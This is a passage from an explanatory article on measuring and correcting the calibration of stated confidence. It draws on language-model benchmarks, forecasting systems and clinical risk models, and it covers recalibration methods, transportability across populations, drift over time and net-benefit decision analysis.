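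Shen also writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every row, but in the last row all three corrections raised the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where it was already well calibrated. This is unsurprising with 200 questions. At 91.8% accuracy, the percentage right in a sample of that size has a standard deviation of about two points, nearly as large as the error the corrections were meant to remove. A closed test might well have selected no change.

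Platt scaling keeps the order of the answers as long as the fitted slope is positive, which it was in all 22 combinations. The AUROC therefore did not change, and it was low to begin with, ranging from 0.468 to 0.655. (A negative slope would have reversed the order, so that the answers with the highest stated confidence got the lowest corrected confidence.)

Isotonic regression also never reverses the order, but it creates ties. It reduced about 20 distinct confidence values to five on average, and to one in the worst cases. A user who wants to check the least certain tenth of the answers may be unable to pick them out, because a much larger group has the same confidence.

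### Forecasts that need pulling in or pushing out

Recalibration also works on forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a study from May 2026, collected yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted the corrections on 1,917 questions that were settled between April and July 2025, then tested them on 1,614 that were settled between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

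| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.723 |
| Average of three forecasts | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.724 |
| Small language model as corrector | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling removed two-thirds of the ECE and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.723. The corrector in the last row is a language model with about a billion parameters, which Dai and colleagues trained on both outcomes and human forecasts. Its input includes the question as well as the forecast, which makes it closer to model extension than to recalibration. The extra information lets it change the order of the forecasts, and the AUROC rose slightly.

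Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so their method differs from logistic recalibration. This version changes forecasts even when they are already well calibrated. If it is set to preserve probabilities near 50%, it turns a forecast of 99% into 88%. It worked well for Claude Sonnet 4 but less well for Qwen3-8B, where it reduced ECE from 0.164 to 0.094, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.054. On questions from Kalshi, both corrections increased the ECE of the two Qwen models.

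The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, needed a correction in the outward direction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how ten language model agents search the news and forecast independently before a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. The researchers found that the models hedged towards 50%, for example by stating 60% when 85% would have been justified. They therefore multiply the log-odds of the final forecast by √3, or about 1.73. The equivalent formula for the probability p is

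corrected probability = p^√3 / (p^√3 + (1 − p)^√3)

This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Alur and colleagues call it Platt scaling, but with no intercept it is temperature scaling with T = 0.58. It makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. The correction is mild, since moving 60% to 85% would take a coefficient above 4.

The coefficient √3 comes from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. Alur and colleagues adopted it to avoid overfitting to their test questions, although 2.27 would have scored best on them. The next table gives Brier scores for the agents' average forecast on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test.

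| Correction | Coefficient fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on another question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | Not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The score without correction was 0.1140. For the middle column, the researchers fitted each question's correction using only the other questions. The fixed coefficient did almost as well as one fitted to similar questions. It did better than one fitted to a different set, which shows that a reasonable value chosen in advance can work better than an estimate from poorly matched data.

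Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from training on human feedback. But they found that the same formula also improved the forecasts of human superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, with a best coefficient of 1.72. Training on human feedback can't explain that improvement. Averaging may contribute to the hedging in both cases, because when several forecasters each hold part of the evidence, their average forecast tends to be too cautious.

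The coefficient should be checked before it is used on another system. Dai and colleagues found the stated forecasts of single models overconfident, which needs a different correction. The invented Model B's confidences are already too extreme. Applying √3 to them would turn 65% into 75% and nearly double the ECE, from 0.10 to 0.195. For Model C, it would cut the ECE to 0.064.

### Too few cases for a free curve

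*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, July 2026) shows what can happen when data are scarce. The study predicts which people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop dementia. Half of the 330 people used to build the model developed it, compared with 18% of the 411 people in a later group. Bondade used 205 of the later group to fit two corrections and the other 206 to test them.

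| Predictions | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.72 | 0.140 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.117 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.120 |

The original predictions were underconfident, although the paper calls them overconfident. Platt scaling overcorrected and made them too extreme. If it acted on the log-odds, dividing the slope before correction by the slope after it gives the slope Bondade estimated from the first half, about 2.5. The correct slope for the second half was only 1.72. Each half probably contained fewer than 40 people who developed dementia, so chance can easily produce this difference. Bondade notes that the 95% interval for the slope after Platt scaling includes 1, but it runs from 0.45 to 1.002, which is weak evidence of good calibration.

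Isotonic regression did far worse by the slope but only slightly worse by the Brier score, probably because of the risks it assigns at the ends of the staircase. If nobody among the lowest-risk people in the first half developed dementia, it gives everyone in that range a risk of exactly 0%. The analyst then has to substitute a small number to calculate the log-odds, and the resulting extreme values pull the slope down. The slope of 0.14 may therefore exaggerate the overall damage, but a risk of 0% is still a serious error for anyone who later develops dementia. Bondade recommends Platt scaling for small samples and isotonic regression only for larger ones.

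### What the ECE measures after a correction

The STRATOS guidance recalibrates ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, with an intercept and a slope.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |

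Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women on whom they then measured it. The first three results would have been perfect for any model, because logistic recalibration sets its two numbers to make them so. Using the same women also improves the ECE, though it doesn't guarantee a perfect score. With ten groups and 894 women, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, and the recalibrated ADNEX scored below that, at 0.017. The 95% interval, from 0.019 to 0.050, doesn't contain this estimate because Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the women, which adds chance gaps between predictions and outcomes.

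The correction estimates only two numbers from 894 women, so it would probably hold up fairly well in similar patients. Bondade's results show how poorly a correction can hold up when it is fitted to less data. Platt scaling of the log-odds gives a slope of exactly 1 on the 205 people used for fitting, but the slope was 0.68 on the other 206. Testing on the fitting data is even more misleading for isotonic regression. Its ECE there is always 0, because each step of the fitted function equals the event rate of the people on that step.

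Fresh data solve this problem but not the problem of comparing models. After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.026. By that measure the smaller model is slightly better, although its ECE before the correction was more than ten times as high and it got only a third of the questions right. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its corrected confidence almost certainly stayed close to 34% on every answer. The low ECE mainly shows that 200 questions were enough to estimate the model's average accuracy.

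Dai and colleagues also collected human forecasts. The average human forecast had an ECE of 0.055, worse than the 0.034 of Claude Sonnet 4 after Platt scaling. But the human forecast had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with Claude's 0.723, and a Brier score less than half of Claude's. The ECE comparison is between people's original probabilities and Claude's recalibrated ones.

If a study reports only the ECE after correction, readers cannot tell how much of the calibration is due to the model and how much to the correction. The study should also report the ECE before correction, the AUROC, the correction method and the number of answers used to fit it. The correction must be tested on answers that were not used to fit it. If there are too few answers to set some aside for testing, the analyst can divide them into five parts, correct each part with a fit to the other four, and measure calibration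 on all the corrected answers together. The analyst then fits the final correction to all the answers. Repeated runs of the same question should stay in the same part, so that the correction is not tested on questions used to fit it.

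## Whether calibration survives a change of questions, users or time

Testing a correction on answers the analyst has set aside shows how well it works on more questions of the same kind. But users may ask about other subjects, write in other languages, or still be using the model a year later. Transportability is the degree to which a model's performance, including its calibration, holds in a new population. Medical researchers study it through external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different place, time or setting.

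A model often keeps its discrimination in a new setting even when it loses its calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At another hospital, the model still ranked patients well (AUROC close to 0.90), but it predicted about 1.6 times as many resistant cancers as there were (O:E ratio 0.613), and its log-odds were about three times too spread out (calibration slope 0.304).

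### A different mix of questions

Case mix describes which patients or questions the tested population contains and how hard they are. Model F, which always states 70% confidence, shows how much case mix can affect calibration. It was perfectly calibrated on a test that was half geography (85% right) and half law (55% right).

Now a law firm adopts the model, and its staff ask 20% geography questions and 80% legal ones. Accuracy becomes 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 55% = 61%, so the model is overconfident by nine points. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.09 and its calibration intercept falls from 0 to −0.40. Nothing in the model has changed, and it answers each kind of question as well as before. With the shares reversed, its accuracy would be 79% and it would be underconfident by nine points. For any mix of the two subjects,

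mean gap = 15 points − 30 points × share of geography questions

which is zero only when the share is exactly one half.

Model G states 85% on geography and 55% on law, so it stays calibrated whatever the mix. What makes Model F vulnerable is its grouping loss, the variation in true probabilities among answers with the same confidence. If a model is calibrated on the old mix, and its confidence and accuracy on each kind of question stay the same, there is a limit to how far a new mix can move it:

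size of the new mean gap ≤ √(grouping loss) × √(variance of the weights)

The weight of each kind of question is its share of the new mix divided by its share of the old one. At the law firm the weights are 0.4 for geography and 1.6 for law, and their variance over the old mix is 0.36. Model F's grouping loss is 0.0225. The limit is the product of the square roots of these two numbers, 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which equals the gap that appeared. This gap could not be predicted from the ECE of 0 on the original test.

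Hospitals routinely differ in case mix. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, where 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Case mix also affects discrimination, because patients who resemble each other are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

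### A different relation or different measurements

Calibration can also fail because the same inputs now imply a different outcome. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between the start of the study period in 2001 and its end in 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The O:E ratio therefore dropped from 0.73 to 0.37.

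The patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which probably raised the predictions. Yet fewer of them died, so case mix alone can't explain the change in calibration. A patient with given characteristics now had a lower risk than before, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

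The third threat is a change in how people measure the inputs or the outcome. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone therapy came from differences between clinicians. Those who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. A model that uses this predictor could give the same woman different risks depending on who examined her. More careful measurement can even make calibration worse if the model learned from careless records.

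A neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.52 when the developers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the X-ray request. The network had apparently relied on such details, and their link to fractures may differ at another hospital.

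A language model's measured input is the question's wording and the surrounding instructions, and its measured outcome is the judge's verdict on the answer. The table shows how each kind of change affects the mean gap of Models F and G, starting from an equal mix of the two subjects.

| What changes | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix: 20% geography, 80% law | +9 points | 0 |
| Relation: accuracy on law falls from 55% to 45% | +5 points | +5 points |
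| Measurement: a new judge rejects a tenth of the answers that the old one accepted | +7 points | +7 points |

The second row could describe a change in the law after the model was trained. Model G's more informative confidence protects its calibration against a new mix of subjects, but not against the other two changes.

### Measuring how different the new population is

A good result on new patients is hard to interpret without knowing how much they differ from the original patients. If the two groups are very similar, the test shows only that the result is reproducible. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) therefore divides external validation into three steps.

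The analyst first compares the two populations by fitting a "membership model", a logistic regression that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict whether a patient comes from the original sample or the new one. An AUROC near 0.5 means the two samples are nearly indistinguishable. The analyst can also compare the predicted log-odds in the two samples. A higher average in the new sample means its patients have higher predicted risk, and a wider spread means they are more varied and should be easier to rank.

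In the second step, the analyst runs the usual tests of the intercept, slope, AUROC and calibration curve. In the third, the analyst uses the findings from the first step to interpret those results and decides whether the model needs a new intercept, a new slope or a more thorough revision.

Debray and colleagues tried this on a model for deep vein thrombosis, built with data on 1,295 primary care patients.

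| Sample | Membership AUROC | Patients with a clot | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 22% | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| New sample 1, primary care | 0.56 | 16% | −0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| New sample 2, primary care | 0.71 | 13% | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| New sample 3, secondary care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Patients in sample 1 had almost the same characteristics as the original patients but fewer clots, and the predictions were clearly too high. With an intercept of −0.52, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 13%. Either the model lacked an important predictor or the effects of its predictors had changed. Sample 2 differed most from the original, yet its predictions were right on average. Similarity in case mix is therefore not a reliable sign of good calibration. Debray and colleagues recommend a new intercept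 for sample 1, and a new intercept and slope for sample 3.

Researchers can make the same comparison between the benchmark used to measure a language model's calibration and the questions its users ask. At the law firm, a membership model based on subject would have an AUROC of 0.65, similar to the values for samples 2 and 3. Comparing confidences would not reveal this difference, because Model F's stated confidence is 70% in both places. The comparison would be almost as uninformative for real models whose stated confidence is 95% on nearly everything.

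The choice of features also matters, because a classifier given the full text could probably tell polished benchmark questions from hasty chat messages by style alone, and style may have little to do with accuracy. Debray and colleagues warn that a membership model depends strongly on its variables and can overfit. Subject, language and length would be reasonable features to start with.

### Calibration drift

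Populations also change while a model stays in use. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine learning methods for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission, using patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers built the kidney models with data from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The journal article *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) also covers these models.

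The kidney models' AUROCs stayed around 0.75 throughout. Meanwhile the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have had an O:E ratio of 0.81 by the end.

Davis traced the drift to more than one cause. Overestimation grew with every method as event rates fell. The kidney models also drifted apart from one another as the relationships between the predictors and the outcome changed. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than regressions. In predicting deaths, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients did about as well as the random forest. No method avoided drift, so all the models needed regular checks.

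*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, likewise found that calibration deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination. Calibration slopes and intercepts drifted substantially while the AUROC remained acceptable. The deterioration was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available than with patient demographics or outcome rates, whereas falling event rates were the clearer signal in Davis's data. A hospital therefore can't know in advance which change to watch for, and has to measure calibration directly.

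### What to expect at the next site

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because populations, measurements and medical practice all vary. One external validation covers a single place and time, and even good results in dozens of places wouldn't guarantee good calibration in the next. They would rather researchers test promising models in many settings and measure how much the results vary than keep developing new models. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes how large collections of health records and combined data from many studies make such testing possible.

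To pool the results, researchers usually assume that each site has its own true value of, say, the calibration slope. They estimate the average of those values and how much they vary. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, but a doctor at a new hospital needs a prediction interval for that hospital's own value:

average ± t × √(variance between sites + squared standard error of the average)

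The multiplier t is about 2 with many sites and larger with few. Adding sites shrinks the standard error but not the variance between sites, so the prediction interval never narrows to a point.

Researchers tested a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
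| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

On average the model overestimated the risk of death, but deaths at a new hospital might range from a quarter of the number it predicts to nearly double that number. Applying the same shift everywhere would therefore make its predictions worse at some hospitals. The whole interval for the calibration slope lies well below 1, so the model's predictions are likely to be too extreme wherever doctors use it. A correction to the spread could therefore be reused at new hospitals, whereas a correction to the average needs local data.

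Very few language model studies cover enough question sets for a prediction interval to be useful. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy at a stated confidence of 95 averaged 85% across three question sets, with a standard deviation of four points. A simple 95% prediction interval for a fourth set runs from 65% to beyond 100%. With ten question sets that had the same mean and spread, it would run from about 75% to 95%. With thirty, it would still extend eight points either side of the mean, although the confidence interval for the mean would extend only 1.5 points. These calculations assume that the next question set resembles the previous ones about as much as they resemble each other.

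### When a correction moves to other forecasts

A recalibration method that works in one setting can also fail in another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the AIA Forecaster's correction, which multiplies log-odds by √3, to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The questions came from ForecastBench, the same public test as before, but from its releases between May and July 2026. There were 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, and each group counted for half the score.

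This doesn't show that GPT-5.1's forecasts were too extreme, because the correction can overshoot and harm even forecasts that are slightly too timid.

Several things had changed, including the model, the questions and the instructions, which warned GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence. It may matter more that Alur and colleagues corrected combined forecasts, whereas Yuan and colleagues corrected single ones. Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs, which lowered the Brier score to 0.1417, but they did not report the effect of applying √3 to that average. The increase of 0.0025 is small, and their significance tests don't cover it, so it may be due to chance.

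Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes miscalibration that differed between sources within ForecastBench. Murphy's forecasting system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of international statistics. A single correction for both would be a compromise, so Murphy added a separate offset for each of the benchmark's nine sources:

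new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + offset for the source

A penalty pulls the offsets towards zero, so that a source with little data doesn't get a large offset by chance. Questions from a tenth source would receive only the shared correction, like patients at a hospital where nobody has tested the model.

An offset raises or lowers all of a source's forecasts together. Forecasters often use "overconfident" to mean too extreme, and if Murphy uses it that way, the source needs a lower slope rather than an offset.

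The contrast between the two sources is also weaker evidence about language models than it seems. The DBnomics forecasts came from a statistical method that compares current data with similar past data, because the language model handled seasonal series poorly. The benefit of the offsets is uncertain too. Murphy measured it with the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the shared correction added 0.72 points to the index and the version with offsets added 0.98. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration brought no statistically clear gain. These results may also overstate the benefit, because the same question could appear in both the fitting and test data with different deadlines.

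Dai and colleagues, by contrast, tested their corrections across a real gap in time, and the corrections still worked for Claude Sonnet 4 on questions settled up to six months later. But they made the Qwen models' ECE worse on questions from Kalshi, which was not among the original sources, so corrections that still work after six months may not work on questions from a new source.

### Languages and cultures

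Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the language of the question and found that calibration differs between languages. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the language and the subject matter. Native speakers used local sources to write its 1,064 questions in 11 languages, on topics such as customs, history and idioms. Each question has one short, checkable answer.

Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 34.1% for GPT-5.2 to 68.2% for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but an average gap of 34 points is large.

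Each model's error is calculated over all the languages together, so these figures don't show how calibration varied between languages. Accuracy did vary, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 79.7 on the French questions and 52.8 on the Japanese ones. Part of that gap arises because the Japanese set has a larger share of hard questions. If the model stated the same confidence in both languages, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 27 points more in Japanese than in French.

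Translating a question helps to separate the effect of its language from the effect of its content. In one comparison, the model scored 21.1 on the original-language questions and 25.5 on English translations. The small gain suggests that the main difficulty was local knowledge, which translation doesn't supply.

The high ECEs also partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They encouraged the writers to try their questions on commercial models first, and flagged for possible revision or replacement any questions that three test models often got right. Like the selection for Humanity's Last Exam, this lowers accuracy and makes almost any model look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions about the same cultures.

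One result is also hard to reconcile with the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly on that test, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 32.1 points, but its ECE was 39.1%. Either it was underconfident on some answers, or its accuracy was lower when it also had to state its confidence.

### New prompts and new versions

Changing the prompt can change the measured confidence even when the questions stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues saw this when they asked for verbal labels instead of numbers, and Han and colleagues saw it when they asked o3 to explain its confidence. A correction fitted with one prompt therefore needs retesting before use with another.

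A new version of a model may differ in which questions it answers at all. Chen and colleagues tested two successive versions of Claude Opus on the same questions.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Wrong answers | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| Non-committal answers | 17.8% | 38.8% |
| Accuracy when it committed to an answer | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| Score on French questions | 67.8 | 68.9 |
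| Score on Chinese questions | 43.9 | 11.3 |

The last two rows give the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it answered, so a model that often declines to answer gets a low score.

These figures concern accuracy, not calibration, but they affect any comparison of the two versions' calibration. If an analyst measures calibration only on the questions each version answered, the two versions are tested on different questions. The newer version probably answered fewer Chinese questions and fewer that it found hard, and its calibration could look better for that reason alone. An analyst can check for this by also comparing the versions on the questions both answered.

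In clinical terms, a new version of a language model is a new model, and the old version's calibration is only indirect evidence about it. A company may also change a model's instructions or search tools without changing its name. A calibration result is easier to interpret if it is reported with the exact version, prompt, tools and date.

### External validation with secret training data

A medical researcher can usually keep the patients used to build a clinical model apart from those used to test it. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a test question is new to the model. If the model memorised the answers, its high confidence will look justified on the test but may not be justified on new questions.

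Some overlap between the test questions and the training data is legitimate, however, because users also ask about things that were in the training data. A test containing only unfamiliar facts would misrepresent their questions. The model should be as familiar with the test questions as it is with the questions users will ask.

Forecasting questions avoid memorised answers if the events happen after the model's training. But researchers often ask about past events as though they were still in the future, and then a web search can reveal the outcome. Murphy filtered search results by date and had a second language model remove pages with later information. A third model then flagged 21 of the 1,377 remaining results, which is only 1.5%, but these affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the system had searched the web. Murphy also cautions that a model may have been trained on information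 from after its developer's stated cut-off date. Making forecasts before the event and scoring them afterwards avoids both problems.

An analyst who recalibrates a model's confidence knows which answers were used to fit the correction, even if the model's training data are secret. Those answers correspond to the original patients. The analyst can test the correction on another subject, language or month, and can use Debray and colleagues' first step to measure how much the new questions differ from the original ones.

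The harder problem is that a chatbot has no defined population. A clinical model does, as ClaMPAPP is meant for children with suspected appendicitis, but people can ask a chatbot anything. Even benchmarks built from real queries, such as the Google searches in Natural Questions, are fixed samples of what some people asked in the past. No single test can therefore establish that a chatbot's confidence is calibrated for users in general.

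In medicine, the remedy is to state exactly which transfer a study tests. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 clinical publications and found that about a third of the transfers they were meant to test were only vaguely defined. It also estimates that only about 14% of clinical prediction models had an external validation in 2025, so medicine does not set a good example here. A precise target for a language model might be "this version, with this prompt, on Korean-language questions about employment law, in the three months after we fitted the correction".

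The way to divide the data depends on this target. The analyst can check whether a correction works on new subjects by fitting it to all subjects but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each subject. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the same procedure with hospitals in place of subjects, calling it internal–external cross-validation. It gives a calibration intercept and slope for each subject, from which the analyst can calculate a prediction interval for a new subject. The analyst can check whether the correction lasts by fitting it to earlier months and testing it on later ones.

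Neither design covers subjects that nobody thought to include, so a company also needs to check a sample of what its users ask. If people judge about 1,000 randomly chosen answers each month, the company can estimate accuracy to within about three percentage points and compare it with the model's average confidence. That would reveal the nine-point gap at the law firm if the sample came from that firm. In a sample of all customers, underconfidence elsewhere could cancel out the model's overconfidence at the firm.

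## When miscalibration changes a decision

Model F's nine-point overconfidence at the law firm matters only if it changes what the lawyers do. The model gives 70% confidence for every answer, but only 61% of its answers to the firm are right. A lawyer who checks every answer below 80% confidence would check them all whether the model gave 70% or 61%. A lawyer who checks only answers below 65% would check none of them at 70%, but all of them at 61%.

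### Thresholds and the cost of errors

A decision threshold is the probability above which someone acts. It depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with how good a right one is. Suppose a right action gains one unit and a wrong one costs h units, both compared with not acting. If the probability of being right is p, acting gains p − (1 − p) × h on average. This is zero when p/(1 − p) = h, so anyone who chooses a threshold t has implicitly set

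harm of a wrong action / benefit of a right one = t / (1 − t)

The usual threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, is 10%. This implies that the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of advanced surgery on a benign one. In the STRATOS guidance, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

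### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses this ratio to count right and wrong actions in the same unit:

net benefit = right actions / N − (wrong actions / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of cases, including those in which nobody acted. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443.

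That number should be compared with what doctors could do without a model. Giving no one advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0, while giving it to all 894 women has a net benefit of 0.428, which is high because cancer was common in this group and the threshold is low. ADNEX adds 0.014 over operating on everyone this way, equivalent to giving 14 more women per 1,000 the advanced surgery they need with no extra unnecessary operations.

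A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. The line for treating everyone falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero where the threshold equals the event rate. A model is worth using at the thresholds where its line is the highest of the three. ADNEX had the highest line at every threshold from 5% to 40%, even though the risks it predicted were too low on average.

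### When a model is worse than no model

QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A study of two million patients in the United Kingdom found that they ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but that QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206 (Van Calster et al., 2019). Choosing by AUROC would therefore mean using Framingham and treating nearly twice as many men.

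Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, add that Framingham was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, meaning that treating nobody would have had a higher net benefit. By the formula, net benefit is negative exactly when the event rate among the people selected is below the threshold. Framingham was harmful at the higher thresholds because too few of the selected patients developed the disease to justify treating the rest.

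Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each of many combinations of event rate and discrimination, then distorted the correct risks in different ways. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but only some kinds could make the model worse than using no model.

| Predicted risks | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Too high | Worse than treating nobody, at thresholds above the event rate |
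| Too low | Worse than treating everyone, at thresholds below the event rate |
| Too extreme | Both of the above |
| Too timid | None |

Timid predictions are safe in this sense because they stay near the event rate. When the threshold is far from the event rate, following a timid model means treating nearly everyone or nearly no one, as a doctor without a model would. The other kinds of miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

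A model for testicular cancer shows the effect of overly extreme predictions in real patients. It predicts whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery is pointless. Van Calster and Vickers built it on 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where its calibration slope was 0.53, meaning its predictions were too extreme. Using the model was worse than one of the default strategies at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it on the Indiana patients removed the harm, at least in those patients.

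*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* notes that a decision curve can also dip below a default strategy by chance. A small dip in a small study is therefore weak evidence of harm.

Apart from such chance dips, moderate calibration rules out harm, as Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg's *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (2015) proves. If the event rate matches the predicted risk at every level, each group at or above the threshold has an event rate at least that high, so treating it can't lower the net benefit. Groups below the threshold have lower event rates, so treating them too would not help.

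A decision based on a single risk threshold doesn't require a model to be calibrated at every level of risk. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if the true risk rises with the predicted risk, recalibration can't improve the net benefit of a model that is already calibrated at the threshold. Errors elsewhere don't affect the decision if they leave every prediction on the correct side of the threshold. The expected calibration error (ECE) still includes those errors, and it can be low even when there is a serious error at the threshold.

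### Using an answer without checking it

For a language model, the action could be using an answer without checking it. This saves the user work when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. If one wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good, the threshold is 80%, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. Checking every answer has a net benefit of 0.

Two more invented models each answer 1,000 questions.

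| Model | Right at 90% confidence (500 answers) | Right at 50% confidence (500 answers) | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Y | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |

Models X and Y are both overconfident by ten points on average, and their calibration intercepts are identical. With a threshold of 80%, the user accepts each model's 500 answers at 90% confidence and checks the others. Model X gets 450 of the accepted answers right and 50 wrong, so its net benefit is 0.45 − 4 × 0.05 = +0.25. Model Y gets 350 right and 150 wrong, so its net benefit is 0.35 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.25, and its user would do better to check every answer.

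X is miscalibrated only at 50%, where the user checks the answers anyway, while Y is miscalibrated at 90%, on answers the user trusts. Recalibration would lower Y's 90% to 70%, so the user would check those answers too and Y's net benefit would rise to 0. It would not reach X's +0.25, because neither group of Y's answers is right 80% of the time. Half of the difference between the models therefore comes from Y's miscalibration and half from X's better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 for Y).

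At other thresholds the comparison comes out differently:

| Threshold | Accept everything | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 70% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 90% | −3.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

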